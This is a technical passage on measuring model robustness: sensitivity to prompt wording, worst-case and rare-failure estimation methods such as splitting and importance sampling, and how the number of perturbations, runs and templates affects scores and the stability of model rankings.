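Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of this kind, RobustAlpacaEval, in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a small, varied set, then checked and corrected the paraphrases by hand. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's responses with its own. The scores are win rates, where 50% means the two models' responses are equally good. For each request, the researchers recorded the average, lowest and highest score over the eleven wordings, including the original, then averaged each of these over all requests.

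| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.23 | 29.18 | 9.38 | 54.86 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.57 | 31.04 | 8.73 | 62.38 |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.48 | 23.97 | 4.83 | 52.05 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.61 | 19.52 | 5.42 | 43.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.56 | 21.82 | 4.22 | 45.26 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.46 | 19.96 | 5.44 | 39.88 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 16.32 | 15.27 | 4.42 | 36.60 |

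Gemma 1.1 7B has the highest average score, while Llama 2 70B has the highest worst-case score, by only 0.65 points. Mistral 7B ranks fourth by average score and last by worst-case score. All these models are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

The gap between worst and best reflects both the effect of wording and noise in the judge's ratings, because a judge may rate two equally good responses differently and the worst score is the lowest of eleven ratings.

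### Bad wordings differ between models

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the same paraphrases were bad for every model. The three Llama models shared a worst paraphrase on only 2% of requests, the two Gemma models on 13%, and all seven models on close to none. If each model's worst paraphrase were picked at random from the eleven, the Llama models would agree on 0.8% of requests and the Gemma models on 9%, so the observed overlap is barely more than chance.

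They then compared the models' full rankings of the eleven wordings using Kendall's W, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1. They describe agreement as moderate within the Llama and Gemma families and much lower among all seven models. But W depends on the number of models, because it averages 1/m, not 0, when m models rank the wordings independently. The last column of the table removes this effect by converting W to the average rank correlation between pairs of models, (mW − 1)/(m − 1).

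| Models compared | W | Expected by chance | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three Llama models | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
| Two Gemma models | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| All seven | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.11 |

On this scale, agreement is weak everywhere and hardly stronger within a family than across families. Noise in the ratings would also weaken agreement. Whatever the cause, an evaluator cannot use one list of bad wordings to find every model's worst case.

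The models could not reliably identify which wordings worked badly for them either. When Cao and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B its best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would lead to the better response, it chose correctly 59% of the time. The two smaller Llama models and ChatGPT did no better than chance.

A form of voting did raise the worst case. At each step, the program averaged the model's next-word probabilities over all eleven wordings, which produced one response for all of them. The worst case for Llama 2 70B rose from 9.38 to 31.36, slightly above the model's former average. For Llama 2 13B it rose from 4.83 to 17.26, but the average fell from 23.97 to the same 17.26. Most of the gain in the worst case comes from giving all eleven wordings the same response, which makes their worst score equal to their average. A new user's wording would need its own set of paraphrases,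 which might produce a different response, and the experiment did not measure that variation.

### Stable averages and changing answers

Real models can have stable averages but unstable answers, as P does. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. They turned off random sampling so that differences between answers would come from the wording. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but in the most extreme case 47% of questions received conflicting answers.

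On TruthfulQA, for example, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% with the original wording and 51.0% on average over all wordings, yet its answers conflicted on 30.8% of the questions. Some of these conflicts may be between a wrong answer and no attempt, which are graded differently but both count as not correct. The share of questions that GPT-3.5 got right in some wordings but not in others is therefore at most 30.8%.

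Faghih and colleagues call the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording *reliable capability*, and the share it answers correctly in at least one wording *maximum capability*. For P these are 0% and 100%, and for Q both are 90%. Maximum capability can overstate what a model is capable of when it can guess. On a yes-or-no question, a model that flips a coin for each of ten wordings will almost certainly be right at least once.

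On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every model's average accuracy over the wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than its accuracy with the original wording. A majority vote over the wordings recovered most of the loss. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% with the original wording, 89.7% on average and 93.6% by majority vote. This suggests that the errors were scattered over the wordings, as in P. Flawed paraphrases could produce the same pattern, and strong and weak models lost similar amounts, which fits that explanation. In a check of about 1,250 paraphrases, human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% asked exactly the same thing as the original, so a few may have changed the question.

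### Why the score falls as the number of versions grows

Suppose the model answers question i correctly in a share pᵢ of all possible versions, and the evaluator draws k versions independently. The probability that all k answers are right is pᵢᵏ, so the expected score is

average over i of pᵢᵏ

This falls as k grows, unless every pᵢ is 0 or 1, and approaches the share of questions that the model never gets wrong. The table compares two models with 98% mean accuracy, one with errors spread evenly over all questions and one that always fails on the same 2%.

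| Versions that must all be right | Errors spread evenly | Errors on the same 2% of questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98 | 98 |
| 4 | 92 | 98 |
| 16 | 72 | 98 |
| 64 | 27 | 98 |

Each model is the same in every row. An all-versions-correct score therefore means little unless k is reported with it, and an evaluator can make almost any model look unreliable by adding versions.

Worst-template accuracy also tends to fall as the evaluator adds templates, but usually far more slowly, because averaging over many questions evens out chance differences. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time under each of ten templates and its errors are independent. With 1,000 questions, its worst-template accuracy will be about 88.5%, and its per-item worst case will be about 35%.

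Cao and colleagues measured how the worst-case win rate of Llama 2 70B falls as wordings are added, averaging over all possible subsets of the eleven wordings. The rate was 29.2% with one wording, 21.0% with two, 14.0% with five, 9.9% with ten and 9.4% with eleven. They consider ten paraphrases enough because the curve flattens. But the eleventh wording still lowered the rate by more than 5% in relative terms, so 9.4% is the result for eleven wordings, and more wordings could lower it further.

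Increasing k can also change a ranking. Suppose one model answers each question correctly in 95% of its versions, while another always fails on the same 10% of questions and always answers the rest correctly. The first model scores higher when k is 1 or 2, but lower at k = 3, with 85.7% against 90%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports such changes in safety tests that run the same prompt many times. Many combinations of prompt and model showed no failures in three runs or fewer, and further runs changed the order of the models.

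### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, applies the all-correct rule to questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It tests 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, or 16 right answers in all.

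The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. Under the all-correct rule, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so none of them failed every attempt on any family.

Part of this drop arises because a model must get all 16 answers right to pass a family. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on single attempts. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, it would pass 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of the families. If all its errors fell in families that it always got wrong, it would pass 97.8%. Its actual score of 92.4% is much closer to the second figure, so its errors are concentrated in relatively few families.

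The all-correct score mixes different causes of failure. A model may give different answers to an identical prompt or be sensitive to wording, or one variation may be harder for it than the others. Changing the objects in a picture can also change the correct answer, so some variations are new test items rather than perturbations. To isolate sensitivity to wording, an evaluator would have to keep the correct answer fixed and compare how much the model's answers vary between wordings with how much they vary between repeated runs of the same prompt.

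Kelly and colleagues argue that automated workflows need this kind of consistency. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on single attempts can still fail most multi-step tasks, because the errors compound. At 97% accuracy per step, with independent errors, a model fails more often than not once a task has 23 steps. But the family score does not estimate success on such a task, because a workflow usually consists of different steps, and errors on unrelated steps are less likely to coincide than errors within a family. At Astra's single-attempt accuracy, the chance of getting 16 unrelated steps all right is about 70%, well below its family score of 92.4%.

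The benchmark also does not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four attempts. People make mistakes on these questions too. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the original questions. If people's errors were independent and equally common on the variations, they would get all 16 answers right in about 21% of families. A fair comparison would need to give people and models the same number of attempts.

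## How many perturbations must be sampled, and can sampling find the worst case?

The number of perturbations needed depends on the aggregation rule. A mean over a large test set may need only one perturbation per item, while a tolerance of 1% needs hundreds of draws for every input. For pixel noise, random draws usually cannot find the worst case.

Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 model runs and wants the mean accuracy over perturbations. With n randomly chosen test items and k independent perturbations of each, the standard error, or typical distance between the estimate and the true mean, is

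√( V₁/n + V₂/(nk) )

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model is right on a perturbed copy of item i. V₁ is the variance of pᵢ across items, and V₂ is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). *Brittlebench* splits total variance into the same two parts, item difficulty (V₁) and prompt sensitivity (V₂). The table assumes a mean accuracy of 80% and V₁ = V₂ = 0.08.

| Items | Perturbations per item | Model runs | Standard error, in points |
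| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.8 |

Extra perturbations shrink only the second term. With 100 items, the standard error cannot fall below 2.8 points, because those items may be easier or harder than the ones the model is given later. If the evaluator cares only about these particular items, such as a fixed list of road signs, the first term drops out and more perturbations do help.

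Prompt templates add a third term, because all the questions share the same few templates. If template averages have a standard deviation of 3 points and the evaluator draws five templates, the choice of templates alone contributes a standard error of 1.3 points, no matter how many questions there are.

### When no failures appear

If a model fails on a share v of perturbations, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent draws is (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for v gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

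1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Draws without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | One in a million |

A hundred clean draws are therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%, and it takes 299 to rule out 1%.

Estimating a small failure rate v takes far more draws than bounding it. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* that the error has to be judged relative to v, since an error of 0.001 is useless when v is 0.00001. The relative standard error from n draws is √((1 − v)/(nv)), so the draws needed grow in proportion to 1/v. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule, for engineering models, that a relative error of 10% takes about 10^(r+2) draws when the failure rate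 is near 10⁻ʳ. If v is 0.00001, that means about ten million draws.

### Testing an input against a tolerance

Quantile accuracy needs a verdict on every input, so uncertainty about each input matters. Suppose the tolerance is 1% and the evaluator passes an image if the model is wrong on at most one of 100 noisy copies. An image with a true failure rate of 3% then passes with probability

0.97¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 19%

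The table gives the chance of passing, in per cent, for other failure rates and for a test with ten times as many draws.

| True failure rate | At most 1 failure in 100 | At most 10 failures in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 91 | 99 |
| 1% | 74 | 58 |
| 2% | 40 | 1 |
| 3% | 19 | Less than 0.01 |
| 5% | 4 | Less than 0.01 |

These errors do not cancel over a test set. If failure rates are spread evenly on both sides of the threshold, the test with 100 draws passes as many images as an exact test with a tolerance of about 2%. With 1,000 draws, the equivalent tolerance is 1.1%.

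Robey and colleagues used 100 draws per image for quantile accuracy on MNIST, but their appendix gives no number for CIFAR-10 or SVHN. If they used 100 there too, their scores at a 1% tolerance are probably somewhat too high, especially for the ordinarily trained model on CIFAR-10. About 5% of that model's images passed at the 5% tolerance but failed at 1%, compared with 0.6% for the PGD-trained model, so more of its images could pass at 1% by luck. It may therefore trail the PGD-trained model at 1% by more than the published three points.

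An evaluator can limit lucky passes by requiring zero failures in 299 draws. An image with a failure rate above 1% then passes less than 5% of the time, but an image with an acceptable rate of 0.2% fails 45% of the time. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires more draws.

CVaR is also hard to estimate from few draws because it depends only on the tail. With a tail share of 5%, it averages only the five largest losses out of 100 draws. If a model fails on 2% of perturbations, its true CVaR is 0.02/0.05, or 40%. The failure rate estimated from 100 draws has a standard error of 1.4 points, and dividing by 0.05 gives a standard error of 28 points for the CVaR.

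### The lowest score in a sample

A failure that occurs with probability 0.001 per draw has a 9.5% chance of appearing in 100 draws and a 99.3% chance in 5,000. If a model fails this rarely on every image, its sampled worst-case accuracy is about 90% with 100 draws per image and less than 1% with 5,000. Comparing two models therefore requires the same number of draws for each, as with the all-correct scores for paraphrased questions. Using the same perturbations for both models, where possible, also removes some of the random variation from the comparison.

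The gap between the best and worst prompt depends on the number of prompts in the same way. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of 15 small open models, defines this gap as the highest minus the lowest accuracy over four prompt variants, with 500 questions each. Sclar and colleagues took the same difference over ten formats. If accuracies were normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both studies, the gap over ten formats would be, on average, about 1.5 times as wide as the gap over four variants.

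Measurement error also affects the estimate of the worst case, because the template with the lowest measured accuracy is often one that was unlucky with its questions. The top prompt is hard to identify reliably too. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) repeatedly ranked the same prompts under different random seeds. Even with 200 questions, the prompt that most often came first typically did so in no more than 60% of the rankings. An evaluator who picks out a worst template should therefore measure it again on new questions, since its first score is probably too low.

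Random draws can find the true worst case when the list of perturbations is short, though running them all is then simpler. For a perturbation with one or two adjustable numbers, such as a rotation, a fine grid comes close to the worst case. But in the earlier CIFAR-10 calculation with a flat boundary, pixel noise ten times as long as the shortest damaging perturbation crossed the boundary only about once in 70 million draws. A 95% chance of seeing one failure would take about 210 million draws for a single image, while a gradient search might need only a few dozen steps. One failure in a sample proves that the worst-case score for that image is 0, but a sample without failures leaves the worst case unknown.

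### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues estimate very small failure probabilities by splitting one rare event into a chain of common ones. Their method needs a graded score s for each perturbed input that shows how close the network is to failing. For a classifier, s is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class, so the answer changes when s reaches 0. In their first experiment, the algorithm, *adaptive multi-level splitting*, ran as follows:

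1. Draw 10,000 perturbations from the perturbation rule and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of them reach, or set it to 0 if that level would be above 0.
3. Record the share that reaches the level, which is normally 10%.
4. Discard the rest and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
5. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the allowed set or takes s below the level. This spreads the copies over the region above the level.
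6. Repeat from step 2 until the level is 0, then multiply the recorded shares.

If four rounds each keep 10% of their samples and 32% of the fifth set reaches 0, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.32, or 3.2 in 100,000. The probability to be estimated at each stage is about one in ten or higher.

When failure is impossible, the level keeps rising but never reaches 0, so the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running product falls below a chosen threshold, P_min, and report a probability of 0. Because the product can only decrease, a reported 0 means that the final estimate would have been below P_min, but it does not prove that there are no failures.

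They tested the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal proofs had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties and could not violate the other 328. Plain sampling, with ten billion draws per property, found no violation for eight of the 172, while splitting found a violation for all of them. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property and splitting about three seconds. Both methods were also right about the other 328, but this was guaranteed because those properties had no violations to find.

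How many evaluations splitting saves depends on how rare the failure is. Step 5 can require ten million network evaluations per round, so the estimate of 3.2 in 100,000 would take about 40 million. The same number of plain draws would contain about 1,300 failures and give a relative error of about 3%, which is better than splitting could achieve with 10,000 copies. At one in ten billion, splitting needs about 90 million evaluations, while plain sampling needs a trillion for a 10% error. Splitting might work with fewer evaluations, because changing the number of copies or steps made little difference on this small network as long as each round kept 10% of the copies.

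On image classifiers, the estimates closely matched plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to check. CIFAR-10 needed more steps per round than MNIST, which has about a quarter as many input values. For a network with about two million parameters on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, each estimate for one image at one noise budget took 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, a test set of 10,000 images would take 69 days on the same machine, so the method suits a close study of selected inputs better than a routine benchmark.

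Webb and colleagues also tracked an MNIST network while it trained to resist perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. They estimated its failure probability on 50 test images at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with P_min set to e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The network was already mostly robust at 0.1 before this training. Its robustness improved at 0.2, but at 0.3 it began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. Plain sampling could not have tracked changes in such small probabilities.

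Failure probabilities like 10⁻¹⁰⁹ are of little use against an attacker, who needs only one damaging perturbation. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more in that case, and that failures may occupy a region whose probability is below P_min or even zero. The random steps can also miss a small pocket of failures if s stays low all around it, because s then doesn't guide the copies towards the pocket and they may all gather elsewhere.

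### Importance sampling and newer estimators

Another approach, *importance sampling*, draws from a different distribution in which failures are common, then weights each failure by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. The estimate can be too low if the evaluator overlooks a failure region. Suppose the perturbation is a single number from a standard normal distribution, and the model fails below −4 and above 4, which gives a failure rate of 6.3 in 100,000. An evaluator who knows only about the upper region might draw from a normal distribution centred on 4. About half of the draws then fail, and the estimate quickly settles at 3.2 in 100,000, half the true rate. The method is still unbiased in theory, because a draw below −4 would have a weight of at least 26 billion, but such a draw occurs less than once in a quadrillion. The error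 bars don't show that a region is missing, since they reflect only the failures in the sample.

To avoid this, Bai and colleagues use integer programming to find the most probable point in each part of the failure region, then sample from a mixture of distributions centred on those points. Their guarantees cover piecewise-linear networks with normally distributed inputs, and the method requires access to the network's weights. Adaptive methods learn the new distribution from earlier draws, but they can also miss regions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a two-dimensional test with three failure regions, and such methods easily overlook the third. Nobody can plot the regions for an image with 3,072 dimensions to check whether a method missed one. Webb and colleagues chose splitting partly because importance sampling scales poorly with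 dimension.

Some methods use the network's structure to reduce or avoid sampling. *PROVEN* computes a lower bound on the margin between two classes, written as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. When the noise is random, the distribution of this sum is known or easy to bound, which gives a lower bound on the probability that the answer stays the same. *Robustness of Neural Networks* proposes ruling out the regions where the network provably behaves well and using importance sampling in the rest, but reports no experiments.

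In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduce the newest of these estimators, a variant of splitting that replaces the hand-written score s with a learned one. The learned score measures how close an input's internal features are to those of known failures. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, they estimate that the standard splitting scheme needs about 100,000 evaluations, compared with ten million for plain sampling. On MNIST, where plain sampling could supply the true rates, the learned score reduced the average error by a factor of 400 to 500 compared with a tuned version of the standard scheme. However, the evaluator needs labelled examples of failures before starting, and a kind of failure missing from those examples may have quite different features.

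SCARCE also has a statistical guarantee against large overestimates, which holds even if the evaluator stops early. Under the theorem's assumptions, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true failure probability. Someone deciding whether a system is safe enough needs a guarantee that the estimate is not far too low, which the theorem does not provide.

### PromptEval

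Language models are slower to run than image classifiers, and evaluators usually want to know template averages rather than one-in-a-million failures. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* presents PromptEval, which estimates the accuracy of every template in a pool from a small part of the grid of questions and templates. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a full grid with 100 templates has 1.4 million cells. PromptEval accurately estimated the quantiles of accuracy across templates from about 28,000 cells, as many as two templates run in full.

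Averaging each template's available answers would give poor estimates. With 200 answers spread over 100 templates, each template gets two, so its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If every template had a true accuracy of 80%, about four would score 0% and about 32 would score 50%. The templates would seem to differ widely, and the low quantiles would be far too low.

PromptEval instead borrows a model from educational testing, where different pupils may answer different questions. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that template i gives a correct answer to question j is

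P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

where θᵢ is the quality of the template and βⱼ is the difficulty of the question. If θᵢ is 1, the probability is 73% on a question of difficulty 0 and 27% on one of difficulty 2. A template that happened to get hard questions is therefore not penalised for it. More elaborate versions predict θᵢ from the template's text or from features such as line breaks and colons, so that similar templates inform each other.

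The method also determines which cells to sample. At each step, the program picks a template with the fewest answers so far, then a question with the fewest answers among those not yet tried with that template. This balances the data across templates and questions, whereas purely random choices would leave some templates with hardly any data. After fitting the model, the program fills in each template's missing answers with predicted probabilities, computes the template's average and takes the quantiles of these averages.

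All versions of PromptEval beat simple averaging on three benchmarks. With 200 answers, typically around 1% of the grid for one task, the versions that use template features estimated the median accurately, but extreme quantiles usually needed more. The advantage over averaging shrank when the pool had a fifth as many templates.

The researchers treat the 50% quantile as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as the low end for a user who knows little about prompts. These readings assume that the pool of templates resembles the prompts people write. About one template in twenty scores at or below the 5% quantile, but beginners may write such prompts much more often than that, or never.

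The Rasch model also assumes that a better template is better for every question. Much of the variation in Sadrieh's results was specific to particular questions, which suggests that this assumption is wrong. The resulting error in estimates of template averages is limited because question-specific effects partly average out, but the fitted model can't be used for per-item worst cases.

Question-specific effects can create apparent differences between templates. On individual MMLU subjects, which average about 250 questions, most of the 15 models had an average gap of around 10 points between their best and worst templates. If a model has 70% accuracy, half of the variance in its answers comes from the prompt, and all templates are equally good in the long run, the best and worst of 100 templates would still differ by about 10 points on 250 questions. The published gap is therefore weak evidence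 that some templates are better than others on new questions.

### ReliableEval

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, ask how many rewordings of a benchmark an evaluator needs. They call an evaluation reliable if the sample's mean and variance are both within ε of their values over all allowed rewordings, with probability above 1 − δ. They suggest ε = 0.01, or one accuracy point, and δ = 0.1. The recipe works as follows:

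1. Run one reference model on a large number of rewordings, 100 in their experiments.
2. For each smaller number n, take subsets of n rewordings and measure how far each subset's mean and variance are from those of the full 100.
3. Choose the smallest n for which 95% of the subsets are within ε.
4. Run all the models on n random rewordings and report the distribution of scores as well as the mean.

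They applied it to five models from 2024 and early 2025. The last column of the table shows the estimated number of independent rewordings needed to keep the mean within one point 95% of the time, based on their published variances on GPQA and a normal approximation.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Variance | Standard deviation, in points | Rewordings needed, about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-3 | 0.47 | 0.0003 | 1.7 | 12 |
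| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.43 | 0.0004 | 2.0 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.0009 | 3.0 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 0.0010 | 3.2 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.29 | 0.0051 | 7.1 | 196 |

The numbers differ by a factor of 16, so the choice of reference model matters. Lior and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, whose number would be large enough for the first three models but too small for DeepSeek-V3. They also found that the smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave an upper limit for the 70B model, so the first step can use less compute. However, two models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule.

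The recipe also draws its subsets from the same 100 rewordings that it treats as the ground truth, so the deviation shrinks to zero as n approaches 100. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, the recipe would stop at about 67 rewordings instead of 196. The margin of 0.01 is also far too loose for the variance. All the published variances are below 0.01, so an evaluator could report zero for every model and still meet the requirement.

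*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, follows ReliableEval, using up to ten versions of each of its 222 questions, or 2,131 prompts per model. If its scores varied like those in the first table of this section, the standard error would be 2.0 points, and unlimited rewordings would reduce it only to 1.9. Adding questions would therefore help more than adding rewordings if the results are meant to generalise beyond these questions.

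### Separating the wording from the model's own randomness

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it normally draws each word at random from a probability distribution. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, however the question is worded. If an evaluator runs ten wordings once each, about two will fail, and the model will look sensitive to wording even though wording has no effect.

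One remedy is to switch off the random draws, as Faghih and colleagues did, so that the model always produces its most probable next word. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026), which perturbs the abstracts of papers given to automated reviewers, does the same. This doesn't remove all randomness. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic CHAOS* that rounding varies slightly with the order in which a computer adds numbers, and that this order can depend on which other users' requests the server is processing. If two words are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between supposedly identical runs.

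Switching off the draws also changes what the evaluator measures. Suppose the model answers a question with a single word, right or wrong. If a new wording lowers the probability of the right word from 51% to 49%, the model without random draws goes from always right to always wrong, while a user with ordinary settings would hardly notice. If the probability falls from 95% to 55%, the model without random draws shows no change, but the ordinary user sees nine times as many errors. The first case shows that such tests can exaggerate fragility, although Joshi and colleagues argue that they consistently underestimate it.

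The alternative is to keep the settings that users will have and run each wording at least twice. The evaluator then measures how often the verdict changes between two runs of the same wording and how often it changes between runs of two different wordings. Half the second rate is the total variance within questions, and half the difference between the rates is the variance due to wording. If verdicts change on 12% of questions between runs of the same wording and on 20% between runs of different wordings, the total variance is 0.10 and wording accounts for 0.04, or 40% of it.

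Measuring the raw gap between the best and worst wording takes many more runs. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time whatever the wording, ten runs of each of ten wordings would still produce a gap of about 39 points by chance. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests models on data science tasks, repeats each prompt about 100 times. That would reduce the chance gap to about 12 points. One run per wording is enough to measure mean accuracy over a large test set, because the randomness averages out over the questions.

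*SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends starting with a few runs and continuing until the estimate reaches a chosen precision or the money runs out, rather than fixing the number of runs in advance. This can save many runs, but the stopping rule has to use a suitable confidence interval. The textbook interval for a proportion has zero width when all the results so far are the same. A program using it would stop after ten runs without a failure and report perfect precision, even though the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

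## When do robustness scores give a trustworthy ranking of models?

In some cases the evaluator's choices cannot change the ranking. If model X is right on every perturbed input that model Y gets right, X scores at least as high as Y under every perturbation distribution and every *monotone* aggregation rule. A rule is monotone if raising one score never lowers the combined score. Means, quantiles, tail averages and worst cases are all monotone. Some robustness scores are not, such as the drop from clean accuracy, which can grow when a model gets more clean images right.

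Complete dominance of this kind is rare, because even a weak model usually gets something right that a strong one gets wrong. Once the evaluator has chosen a perturbation rule, a weaker condition is enough. X has *first-order stochastic dominance* over Y if, when each model's scores are sorted from lowest to highest, X's score is at least as high as Y's at every quantile. Every monotone aggregation rule that depends only on the distribution of scores then ranks X at least as high as Y.

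Suppose model X scores 70% under template A and 90% under template B, while model Y scores 80% and 60%. If the templates are equally likely, the sorted scores are 70 and 90 for X and 60 and 80 for Y, so X is ahead on the mean, every quantile and the worst case. But a customer who always uses template A should choose Y. The quantile ranking therefore depends on how often each template is assumed to be used. A model that scores higher than another on every template ranks higher under any such assumption.

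### When the quantile curves cross

If each model is ahead at some quantiles, reasonable aggregation rules rank them differently. In the ten-template example, model B (80% under all ten) is ahead at the lowest tenth of the distribution, and model A (30% under one, 90% under the rest) is ahead everywhere else. Ordinary training and PGD training also each lead at some quantiles, which is why ordinary training did better at a 5% tolerance and worse at 1%.

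Some crossings still leave a clear winner for anyone who cares mainly about bad outcomes. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) recommends *second-order* dominance, which requires X's average over its worst p% of draws to be at least as high as Y's for every p from 0 to 100. When this holds, the plain mean and every CVaR rank X at least as high as Y. In our example, A's average over its worst p% is 90 − 600/p for p of 10 or more, so B is ahead when p is below 60, A is ahead when p is above 60, and neither model dominates. If a fifth of requests used the bad template, B would be ahead at every p, although A would still have the higher median.

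The paper's objection that first-order comparisons neglect the low tail applies to the "almost" dominance of earlier work, which tolerates small violations that may fall in that tail. It does not apply to exact first-order dominance, which requires X to be at least as good as the alternative across the whole distribution, including the tail.

### Chance or a real difference

Two tests may rank the same models differently by chance or because they measure different things. Suppose two models have true accuracies of about 80%, one point apart, and the evaluator tests each on a separate set of 1,000 questions. The standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, so the weaker model scores higher about 29% of the time. If the evaluator repeats the whole test with new questions, the two rankings differ 41% of the time.

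To check whether a new perturbation rule, rather than chance, changed a ranking, an evaluator can repeat the old rule with fresh draws. If the order changes as often between repetitions as between rules, chance alone could explain the difference. *Brittlebench* reports that one perturbation reordered six models in 63% of cases, but without such repetitions, nobody can tell how much of that figure comes from chance.

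Jung and colleagues found that the rankings of 6,466 networks under different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated. Chance is a poor explanation, because each accuracy came from 10,000 images. The tests measured different abilities. ResNet18 and ResNet50 also swap ranks between random noise and a learned distribution, at least partly because those two tests measure different abilities.

### Rank correlation

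Two measures of agreement between rankings are common. *Kendall's τ* counts pairs of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The share of pairs that change order is therefore (1 − τ)/2. *Spearman's ρ* uses the number of places d by which each of K models moves:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ are both 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If two adjacent models in a ranking of five swap places, τ is 0.8 and ρ is 0.9, whether the swap is at the top or the bottom. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that the same model comes first in both rankings.

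*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 15 models under three prompt variants. The average τ between variants was 0.683 for the overall score, so about 17 of the 105 model pairs changed order. One model moved seven places, but the large moves happened in the middle of the table, where a change of 0.01 to 0.02 in the score can shift a model by several places. The scores of all 15 models span 0.242, and the groups at the top and bottom stayed separate.

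Rewording a judge's instructions can also reorder models. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had a language model grade four others under five paraphrases of the grading prompt. For correctness on SQuAD v2, a reading test, τ between the rankings was only 0.18, so on average about two and a half of the six model pairs changed order from one paraphrase to another. Each run used 100 test items, so a few changed verdicts would be enough to reorder models with similar scores.

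A ranking can change for a real reason that has little to do with what the evaluator wanted to measure. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 templates and scored the results in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice tests takes the option the model gives the highest probability. In the alternative, the model writes an answer and a language model judges whether it matches the correct one. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between templates for the same four open models.

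| Benchmark | Option probabilities | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Much of the apparent sensitivity to templates came from the scoring method. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when scored with option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. On MATH, where the conventional scoring program already recognises equivalent formulas, the correlation was 0.96 with both methods.

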